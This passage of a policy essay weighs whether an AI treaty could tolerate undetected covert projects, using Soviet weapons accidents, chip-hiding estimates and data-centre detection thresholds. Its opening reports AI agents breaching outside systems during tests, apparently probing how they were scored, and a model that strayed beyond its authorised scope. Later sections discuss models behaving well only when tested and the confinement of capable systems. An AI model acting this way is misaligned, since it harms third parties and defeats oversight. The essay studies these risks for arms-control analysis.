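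Anadolu Agency reported in July that, according to Anthropic, its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 outside systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two more incidents that came to light only later, one in May involving the software service RubyGems and one in June at an Australian government health portal.

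In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests revealed the fault before the public could use the model, but cancelling a release protects only against harm that begins with the release. Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in remarks quoted on the site of Encode, an advocacy group, that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use their models internally. A covert project might never release anything, so internal use would be its main source of accidents.

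None of these cases was a lasting loss of control. Many of the agents in the July attack stopped when their test runs ended, days before OpenAI stepped in. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, and others got in each other's way.

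It is unclear how much further the agents might have gone. METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's description of the episode as a "warning shot" also calls for some caution. An article on Lawfare, a law and security publication, observes that warnings about how dangerous AI has become can double as advertising for it, though it does not suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in. Hugging Face reported the attack first, and Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' messages themselves, so the basic facts do not depend on OpenAI's account alone.

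The incidents are therefore good evidence that the early steps toward catastrophe can happen. A system acted outside its limits, its developers failed to stop it for weeks, and outsiders were hurt without anyone choosing to hurt them. The incidents are much weaker evidence for the last step, where nobody can stop the system.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the last step would follow. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that AI will keep getting more capable but deny that this must give it power over the world. A system gains power when people give it access to important decisions, and organisations normally do that only after it has done well with less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners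 would switch it off and redesign it long before it ran anything important.

They also put most of the protection outside the AI system. Better cybersecurity and stronger infrastructure would limit the damage from a misbehaving system just as they limit damage from human attackers. This seriously challenges the case against tolerating small violations, because such defences work whether or not anyone has found the project that produced the system, just as submarines protected against undetected violations in the nuclear case. If power grids, banks and laboratories could withstand anything a hidden system might do, inspectors could safely miss it.

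Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay recommends ordinary engineering controls, and OpenAI had not applied many of its own to the tests that went wrong. When it later used the safeguards from its public products, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some tests. That looks like a normal safety failure with a normal remedy. On the other hand, the agents gained unauthorized access during testing to systems at companies whose business includes running other people's software safely.

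The essay also offers only limited reassurance about covert projects. It leaves out military AI, because that involves classified capabilities and different dynamics, and a government's secret project may well be military. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harm from accidents to fall mainly on the country that allowed them, and they compare AI applications with nuclear power stations, which never led to an arms race. But software crosses borders more easily than fallout from a power station, and the July incident spread from one company to others within days. They do mention that an inconspicuous operator's agent might escape, copy itself and cause a catastrophe, but they classify this as a misalignment risk, which they consider by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

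Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk may be zero and research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements removed the doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is like that asteroid, while nuclear war is a risk that more observation will not remove. They oppose restrictions based on speculative risks. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces a newer essay in which they set out the drawbacks of extraordinary measures.

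Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, who gave a 20 per cent probability of a catastrophic outcome in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who has estimated 10 to 25 per cent. In a 2023 survey, 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate such figures, and that forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. The figures also cover AI in general, and none of them is an estimate of the chance that one small, hidden project would lose control of its system, which the last factor in the residual-risk calculation requires.

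Scher and colleagues would not rely on outside defences, because they doubt that humanity could recover from a failure once AI is far beyond human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders need powerful AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. An agreement that kept such systems from everyone who obeyed it would therefore weaken defences against a cheater's runaway system.

Other sceptics argue that a hidden AI system, however clever, begins as software in a building. To overpower a country, it would need weapons, robots and more computers, and it would need factories to build them unless it could make something devastating in a basement. Satellites and spies would probably notice the construction, and other governments could bomb the sites before the system became too strong.

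This reply is strongest where advanced chips and robots are scarce. If an agreement left large data centres and robot factories running legally, a hidden system could try to take them over instead of building its own, as the July agents did on a small scale with other companies' computers. The reply is also weaker against accidents that stop short of conquest, since a system would not need a factory to cripple hospitals.

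If the sceptics are right about the build-up, other countries' actions could decide how much harm a runaway system did. Premise 2 would still hold, since bombing the system's factories counts as containment, but it would matter less because there would be time to act. That time would be useful only if B understood what it was seeing. OpenAI notified Hugging Face once it had traced the attack to its own agents, but a government with a forbidden project would have to admit breaking a treaty to give the same warning.

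## Accidents in secret weapons programmes

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union lied about the outbreak. Telling the truth would have meant admitting to work on weapons it had promised to give up. It had made that promise in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections and is therefore the closest historical test of an arms agreement that nobody could check.

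### Why Washington accepted a ban it could not verify

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and keep only defensive research. Critics of the Vietnam War had begun to oppose the weapons programme. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) names Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, as a key critic. He gave Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use.

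Officials had reached much the same view. For a meeting that Kissinger chaired that October, the National Security Council staff described biological agents as cheap and highly toxic, but hard to control and unreliable. The arsenal was also small. According to *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report that officials from several departments sent to the council in November, the arsenal had only eight aircraft spray devices and no missiles ready to carry germs. The whole programme cost about $36 million a year.

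The nuclear deterrent made it easier to give these weapons up. The council's staff thought that lethal germs would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and that retaliating with them would take too long. Kissinger's notes for the October meeting, which the State Department's Office of the Historian published as *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, described deterring or retaliating with them as "doubtful at best". The November report included the argument that keeping lethal germs might help to deter others from using them, and the opposing argument that they did not appear necessary to deter a strategic attack with such germs. The report did not specify what would deter that attack instead, though in discussing chemical weapons it listed nuclear weapons among the alternatives.

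Officials did not claim that nuclear weapons would protect the country from every kind of cheating. The council's staff considered a secret attack that might kill a large part of the American population. They saw no plausible strategic purpose for such an attack, but thought the United States would probably detect neither the attack nor the attacker. They wrote that the country could do nothing beyond public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

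Britain had proposed a treaty with a procedure for investigating complaints but no routine inspections. The November report's objections included that the United States could not detect violations by its own means, and that accepting an unverifiable ban would make it harder to refuse others. Its most useful argument for the ban was therefore that, if the United States kept only research, it would be "no more endangered" with the treaty than without it, since a Soviet Union that cheated would have the same weapons as one that had never signed.

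The argument is sound, but it works only for a country that would disarm whatever others did. A government that would halt frontier AI work only if its rivals did the same could not use it, because if a rival cheated, the government would have given up its own programme for nothing.

The final convention let a state take a complaint to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the US Senate considered the convention in 1974, the administration's main witness was Fred Iklé, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In his *Statement by the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, Iklé admitted that verification would be difficult in closed societies. He argued for joining anyway because the weapons had "dubious" military value, they were morally repugnant, and a widely accepted ban would discourage a secret competition. He did not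 mention nuclear retaliation. He asked senators not to treat the convention as a precedent for treaties on more useful weapons.

The American record therefore only partly supports premise 1. Nuclear weapons were a background factor, but officials tolerated possible cheating mainly because they thought the forbidden weapons were nearly useless.

The Soviet government evidently disagreed. From the mid-1970s it built Biopreparat, a huge research organisation disguised as civilian, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The United States also kept what it should have destroyed. Wampler notes that the CIA held on to a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order.

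### Sverdlovsk, 1979

The laboratory that leaked was part of Compound 19, a military site in a Urals city of more than a million people. Workers there removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines then ran as usual for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the homes nearby. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, gave a second-hand account in which a technician left a note about the missing filter, but the supervisor did not record it in the logbook that the next shift checked.

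*Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting*, an American study that used the outbreak to test a disease alarm system, reports that the release may have been as little as several milligrams. It lists 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths over 43 days. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths, and one article quoted as many as a thousand. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

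Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People who catch anthrax from infected animals nearly always catch it through the skin. Viktor Romanenko, who worked in the local health service, recalled that he and his colleagues "all understood that this was utter nonsense". They still spent months seizing and testing meat, and KGB agents took medical records from his office, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*.

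The lie caused medical harm, though nobody can say how much. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics taken in that time can prevent it. Had the government admitted the leak, it could have worked out from the wind who was in danger and treated those people first. The authorities did vaccinate tens of thousands of residents from mid-April, but they could not warn the people most at risk without exposing the programme.

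Foreign governments suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. American analysts could not settle whether a gram or several kilograms of anthrax had escaped, or even whether the release was an accident, according to the National Security Archive. Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Moscow refused to let investigators in. The same American agencies had also accused Soviet allies of using poisons known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that eventually proved unfounded. This probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax accusation. Other leading American scientists also trusted the Soviet account, according to the NZ Herald. As late as April 1988, an American intelligence officer's memorandum, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), reported on a public meeting about the outbreak at the National Academy of Sciences.

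In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet military had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. He had been the region's top Communist official at the time and had taken part in the cover-up. Meselson, who had earlier found it plausible that bad meat caused the outbreak, went to the city with a team and established where the victims had been when the spores escaped. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, which he and his colleagues published in *Science* in 1994, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would not produce.

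Some Russian writers still object that the wind at the city's airport rarely blew from the north that April and that people went on falling ill for weeks. But a release lasting a few hours needs only one day of north wind, and the long incubation period explains the late cases.

It took 15 years to establish publicly what had happened, and the programme continued for more than a decade after the accident. Western governments learned the programme's true size mainly from people who had worked in it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. Outsiders might similarly notice an accident in a covert AI project without being able to tell what had caused it.

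The April 1979 accident is a clear example of a treaty violation causing harm that a rival's deterrent could not reduce. American nuclear forces were fully able to retaliate at the time, but that did not protect the people downwind. Regular inspections might have prevented the accident, since they make it hard to operate a plant that produces tonnes of a forbidden agent.

### Aralsk and Kyshtym

In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in Soviet Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill, and three of them, all unvaccinated, died. The first patient was a young fisheries scientist just back from a voyage on a research ship. The ship had passed near Vozrozhdeniya, an island where the Soviet military tested biological weapons in the open air.

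How she caught the disease is disputed. The Soviet investigators concluded that she caught it ashore at one of the ship's ports of call, and smallpox was still circulating in Afghanistan at the time. In 2002 Alan Zelicoff, an American physician, argued that a weapons test had infected her on deck. She had told him that she never went ashore, and he took the three deaths, all from a rare haemorrhagic form of smallpox, as evidence of an unusually dangerous strain. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, had said in 2001 that a test on the island released 400 grams of smallpox material, but he is a poor witness because he had also defended the meat story about Sverdlovsk. The weapons explanation is plausible but unproven, since three deaths are too few to establish that a strain was unusual and no record of the test has become public.

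The response is better documented. Doctors vaccinated nearly 50,000 people in under two weeks, isolated hundreds of contacts and stopped the outbreak. The Soviet Union concealed the outbreak from the World Health Organization, despite being a leading supporter of the organisation's campaign to eradicate smallpox. The outbreak became widely known abroad only in 2002.

Seven years after Aralsk, Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died. This happened even though the laboratory operated openly and the danger was well known. But the British authorities announced the case within days of the diagnosis, and a public inquiry examined the laboratory's failings. Other laboratories then gave up their stocks of the virus, until only two in the world officially held any.

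The third accident happened on 29 September 1957, when a tank of liquid radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret site in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. The tank's cooling had failed, and the waste heated up, dried out and exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own closed city did not appear on public maps.

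Most of the radioactivity fell near the tank, but about a tenth of it formed a plume that contaminated a strip some 300 kilometres long. The authorities moved about 1,000 people out of the worst-affected villages within ten days or so, and roughly 10,000 more over the next two years, without telling most of them why. Nobody is known to have died in the explosion, and estimates of later cancers vary widely.

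The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of the accident by about 1960 but had not published them. Engineers elsewhere who stored similar waste therefore lost years in which they could have checked their tanks for the same fault.

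Less than two weeks after Kyshtym, a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs caught fire at Windscale. Within days, the authorities stopped farms across about 500 square kilometres from selling milk, and in November the government published an account of the fire. It kept the full inquiry report secret for 30 years, but families nearby knew not to drink the milk, and engineers abroad knew that such a reactor could burn.

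### What carries over to AI

A rival's deterrent had no bearing on the accidents at Sverdlovsk, Aralsk or Mayak. The known causes were ordinary. Nobody replaced a filter at Sverdlovsk, and nobody repaired a cooling system at Mayak. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also involved weak controls and missed warnings, in a company with far more outside scrutiny than Compound 19 had.

Of the Soviet cases, only Sverdlovsk involved a hidden violation of an arms treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention did not yet exist when people fell ill in Aralsk, and no agreement barred the Soviet Union from making plutonium when the Kyshtym accident happened in 1957. All three cases are evidence about secrecy, but only Sverdlovsk is also evidence about cheating. One accident cannot establish how often cheaters have accidents, and nobody knows how many other accidents have stayed secret.

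The damage from all three accidents stayed regional, but for different reasons. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the harm at Sverdlovsk was limited to where the wind had carried the spores. The waste at Mayak could not multiply. Smallpox spreads from person to person, but the outbreak stayed in Aralsk because doctors recognised the disease and had a vaccine.

A runaway AI system that copied itself would be most like smallpox in this respect, but there is no vaccine for it, and it might change its behaviour to avoid the people trying to stop it. Unlike a virus, however, software needs suitable computers, and their owners can switch them off or disconnect them. The three Soviet cases caused regional damage, which therefore gives little reassurance about AI, but they give no evidence of global catastrophe either.

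The 1977 influenza outbreak suggests that the effects of a laboratory accident can spread worldwide. That year, a strain almost identical to one from around 1950 reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating naturally for more than 20 years would have changed much more. Nobody has traced its source, and there is no good evidence that a weapons programme was involved.

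### Does secrecy make an AI project more dangerous?

The historical evidence is strongest on what happens after an accident. Secrecy delayed warnings about the accidents at Sverdlovsk and Kyshtym and kept other countries from learning from what happened. A government hiding a forbidden AI project would have similar reasons to stay silent, and delay could matter more if the system was copying itself.

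It is much harder to say whether secrecy makes the accident itself more likely. Birmingham and Windscale had accidents too, and staff at an open laboratory can also forget to fit a filter. The argument that it does rests on three disadvantages of secrecy, some of which may be smaller than they seem.

A secret project has fewer people to question its assumptions. If all twelve engineers cleared to see a training run have worked together for years, they may share a mistake that an outsider would notice. Managers can bring in reviewers from other parts of the government, but those reviewers need clearance and may not want to stop a project their leaders favour.

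A covert AI project also cannot invite outsiders to test its systems. An independent team might find that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The project could run the same kind of test itself, but the testers would often be the people who built the model, or their colleagues.

Poor access to safety research is probably the weakest of these arguments. A covert team can read published papers, and its members may go to conferences under another employer's name. It would miss unpublished findings and could not describe its own problems to outside experts. That could be serious if its system was unusual, because published work might not apply.

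Secrecy could also make a project safer. A covert team would probably have fewer chips than the largest companies, and a less capable system might be easier to contain. The team would have no customers waiting for a release and no competitor's launch to match. Fear of discovery would give it good reason to keep its system off the internet, where unusual traffic might expose the project, and that isolation could also contain an accident.

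The Soviet record gives limited support to this last point. The military tested germs on an island partly because its remoteness helped with both secrecy and safety. But it also put an anthrax plant in a large city, where convenience mattered more than either. The same could happen in an AI project whose engineers wanted to download software or let an agent search the web.

Secret projects can be rushed even without commercial pressure. In its early years, Mayak dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, from which villagers drank, as it hurried to make plutonium for the first Soviet bombs. A covert AI project might rush to meet a leader's deadline or to finish before inspectors found it. Its managers might also believe their own assurances of safety, so fear of disaster would do less to deter them from cheating.

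These effects change the last factor in the residual-risk calculation, the chance of catastrophe if nobody stops the project. That factor is the chance that the developers lose control multiplied by the chance that nobody then contains the system. In an invented example, an open project has a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and the accident then has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 per cent. A secret project with fewer chips is half as likely to lose control, but its silence makes the accident three times as likely to become a catastrophe, so its total risk is 1.5 per cent.

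One could just as easily assume that the smaller project is only a tenth as likely to lose control, which would put its risk at 0.3 per cent. History gives some reason to expect a secret project to respond worse, but it doesn't show how much worse. How much a chip shortage would reduce the risk depends on what a small project could build.

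## How small a dangerous hidden AI project could be

A covert AI project would almost certainly have less computing power than the largest open ones. Premise 3 is that it could still be dangerous, and whether that is true depends on how one measures "small".

A defence ministry worried about falling behind would consider a hidden laboratory small if it had a hundredth of its rivals' computing power. The laboratory would still be dangerous, however much its rivals had, if that was enough to build a system that its developers could not stop.

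The capability at which people could lose control of an AI system stays the same as the leading models improve each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If current trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A covert project that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would lag behind the leading projects, using as much computing as the world leader did five years earlier.

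Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its developers could lose control of it. Companies have sold access to models of Grok-3's generation without losing control of them, so training with 10^26 FLOP and the methods of early 2025 was evidently not enough. The far more capable models behind the Hugging Face break-in did not cause a lasting loss of control either. If such a threshold exists, it is therefore probably above what companies have built so far, and a covert project would have to reach it with the chips it could hide.

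### What a government could hide

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, estimates how many chips China could hide. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict. In this plan, the United States and China jointly control the production of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can inspect. They then let AI advance slowly enough that superintelligence arrives around 2040.

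The plan's supplement on covert projects assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently and that China, also competently, starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins. It estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could then acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The median estimate is about 1.5 million *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. These figures do not account for the chance that someone finds the project later.

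One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a third of that median. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development, so the covert project has 0.25 per cent of the total. That is still a lot of computing power. The same group's earlier *Compute Forecast*, for AI 2027, projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million. On those figures, 500,000 would have been about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2025.

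An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100-equivalents would do about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.3 × 10^15 a second each. Real training often gets less out of a chip, so 10^15 is a reasonable round figure. At that speed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could do 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days and about 1.6 × 10^28 in a year.

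The authors nevertheless expect such a project to advance slowly. They think that computing power is a key driver of AI progress, partly because researchers need it for experiments, and the covert project would have far less of it than the legal ones. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, relays the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and an AI project using the other 1.5 per cent would take "somewhere north of a decade" to set off an intelligence explosion and give its owner a decisive advantage. (In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply.)

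That decade is how long the cheater would need to beat everyone else. Building a system its developers cannot control may take less time. In Plan A, the legal companies build systems as capable as the best human experts by the mid-2030s, and the two governments keep those systems in guarded data centres, where other AI systems and human monitors watch them. The plan relies on this confinement because the systems may not be fully trustworthy. A covert project that reached the same level would have to do all the guarding itself, in secret and probably with a much smaller staff.

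Even a small team might be able to confine a system at that level, and confinement might fail only against superintelligence. If so, control could be lost only near the point at which the project would become decisive, and most of the decade's margin remains. If control could fail earlier, with a system that is very good at hacking but short of superintelligence, the margin is smaller than it appears.

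The estimate also depends on when the deal starts. *AI 2040* treats covert projects as much more worrying if AI has already begun to automate AI research by then, because a cheater would start close to the dangerous level. The deal may also not last. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that *AI 2040* gives it about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. But a collapse would also free the legal companies to race again, and they would soon be a bigger danger than the hidden project.

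Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity at that time. Smugglers have therefore probably already diverted chips on the scale that the scenario assumes.

That smuggling happened under export controls, however, with no inspectors in chip factories and no register of where each chip is. Smugglers only had to get the chips past American officials, and the buyers could then use them in ordinary Chinese data centres. A treaty violator would also have to hide the chips while they drew power and gave off heat. On the other hand, indictments and press investigations account for only about 300,000 of the smuggled chips, so nobody has publicly traced most of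 the chips in the median estimate.

### Finding the hidden sites

An agreement that limits AI by controlling hardware must prevent violations on chips that inspectors know about, keep newly made chips from going anywhere inspectors don't know about, and find chips that a party hid before signing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concluded that as the computing needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impossible. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI.)

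In principle, smaller violations do not make known chips harder to monitor, because inspectors watch each chip individually. If they cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can insist that it be switched off. Newly made chips are also fairly easy to track for now, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, three firms make the special memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Building a secret factory for frontier chips is currently infeasible.

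Inspectors have no list of hidden chips to check, so they have to notice the building that holds the chips. The signs that reveal a data centre disappear as it gets smaller.

- At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers. It may occupy only 2,000 square metres, and such equipment is rare on a building of that size. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 43 per cent of larger ones.
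- At 1,000, it can use the kind of air-cooled chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, and its power use is that of a mid-size business, of which there are millions.

Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten rely heavily on this one small analysis, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They conclude that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They could not rule out that a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

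A covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need between 5 and 50 sites, each holding 10,000 to 100,000 of them. More sites mean smaller buildings, but also more staff, more deliveries and more people who might talk. *AI 2040* judges that someone would very likely discover a project of that size. It is less confident of this than of its claim that better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would settle the question by 2040.

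Koopmanschap and Barten also looked for missing chips in sales figures. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips made so far, public data link 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, or about 5 per cent, unaccounted for. The figure for Plan A is at most 1.5 per cent, largely because its parties would open customer records that are now private. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to ordinary buyers, but a government planning to cheat could hide its purchases among theirs, so the quality of the first census matters a great deal. If no new chips can leave the legal supply afterwards, inspectors need to find only what was hidden on the day the agreement began.

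Splitting training among small sites used to be impractical because chips training one model have to exchange huge amounts of data, which normally requires very fast connections inside a single building. Clark (2025), an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a Google DeepMind method called Streaming DiLoCo that cuts the bandwidth needed to train a model across separate sites by a factor of a hundred while producing models of similar quality. The AI company Prime Intellect had already used an earlier version to train a model of 10 billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has publicly shown that training across separate sites works at their scale. If it does, a project could spread 10,000 H100-equivalents across a hundred containers that inspectors would have to find.

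### Hundreds of thousands of chips, for now

A more reassuring proposal, from October 2026, is a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who belong to a larger research group that supports the pause, described it in an article published by Mint. Factories would stop making chips suitable for training and make only chips that run approved models, some with a model built permanently into the hardware. Governments would phase out older chips, and the pause could last a decade or more.

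They accept that nobody may be able to detect a person training a small model on one computer. But they argue that training a model significantly beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A cheater would need to take over that many chips and keep the world convinced throughout that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

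This is a strong argument about the present. If the danger point lies well beyond Astra, a project able to reach it today would be at least ten times larger than the sites satellites already find. Premise 3 would then be false for now, except perhaps for a government that could spread a very large project over many well-hidden buildings.

Their claim and the findings in *How to Catch a GPU* can both be true, because the number of chips needed to train a given model keeps falling. Suppose a model significantly beyond Astra needs 300,000 chips for six months. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, then five years later about 1,200 chips could train the same model in the same time. The professors acknowledge that how long the pause could last depends partly on the pace of efficiency gains, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training methods improve.

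### The same capability five years later

Efficiency here means how little computing it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. Developers raise it with better training data, model designs and ways of using each operation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, an almost threefold gain each year. Their margin of error ran from five to fourteen months, or roughly 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. They measured how well models predict text, which may not track the abilities that make a system hard to control, and the pace may have changed since 2023.

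A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^23, after five years of threefold annual efficiency gains. With sixfold gains, slightly above the fast end of that range, it would need 10^26 / 6^5, or about 1.3 × 10^22. A thousand H100-equivalents, each doing 10^15 operations a second, can perform 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day. The table also includes cases in which a treaty halves the pace of efficiency research, so five years bring only two and a half years' worth of gains.

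| Efficiency gain over five years | Computing needed | Time on 1,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (today) | 10^26 FLOP | 1,157 days | about 11,600 |
| 3x a year, pace halved | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 74 days | about 740 |
| 3x a year | 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.8 days | about 48 |
| 6x a year, pace halved | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 13 days | about 130 |
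| 6x a year | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.6 hours | 2 |

If the chips run at only a third of their rated speed, every time and every chip count in the table triples. The threefold case would then still take only two weeks on 1,000 H100-equivalents. A cheater that wants to finish quickly now needs a site about as large as the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, but in five years it will need only a few racks of equipment unless something slows the gains.

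The figures cover only the final training run. Developers also use computing power for experiments and failed runs, so a real project would need several times more. The smallest numbers in the last column are unrealistic because a few chips could not hold a large model in memory while training it. However, newer chips do more operations per watt, so a given number of H100-equivalents needs less space and power every year.

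The example also understates what a dangerous system would need, since 10^26 FLOP was the frontier in early 2025. If the danger point takes 10^28 FLOP today, every figure is a hundred times larger. A thousand H100-equivalents would then need about 480 days after five years of threefold annual gains, or 15 days after five years of sixfold gains. Even at the threefold rate, 5,000 of them could finish in a little over three months, at a site half the size that satellites can be expected to spot. At that rate, a high danger point delays the problem by about four years for each factor of a hundred but doesn't remove it.

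The gains must stop somewhere, but perhaps not soon enough to keep small projects from being dangerous. By one rough and much disputed estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 6 × 10^23 over a person's first 20 years, which is close to the threefold figure in the table. This is not a forecast, because brains are not trained the way AI models are and evolution did part of the work before birth. But it does suggest that training very capable systems need not always take 10^26 FLOP or more.

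### Slowing the gains

A treaty could slow improvements in efficiency. Researchers test new methods by training models, so restrictions on computing would let them run fewer tests. Funding would also shrink if companies could not sell better models. A research ban could slow progress further by making certain experiments illegal.

People disagree about how much this would achieve. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one participant claimed that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, cutting the available computing would slow that progress dramatically. Another thought government agencies would be too slow and overloaded to regulate algorithms well, and doubted they could cut the pace of progress by more than half. That participant preferred to dismantle the chip factories, because machines are easier to control than ideas. A third expected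 researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make modest hardware dangerous, and wanted to restrict the publication of AI research.

Chip wear would also hold a hidden project back, but efficiency gains of threefold a year would more than offset it. The participant who wanted to dismantle the factories believed that most GPUs break after about five years. If a fifth of the remaining chips in a hidden stock of 500,000 failed each year without replacement, about 164,000 would be left after five years and 54,000 after ten. With threefold gains, the chips left after five years could do as much as 40 million could have done at the start. If the gains came at half that pace, those chips would match about 2.6 million.

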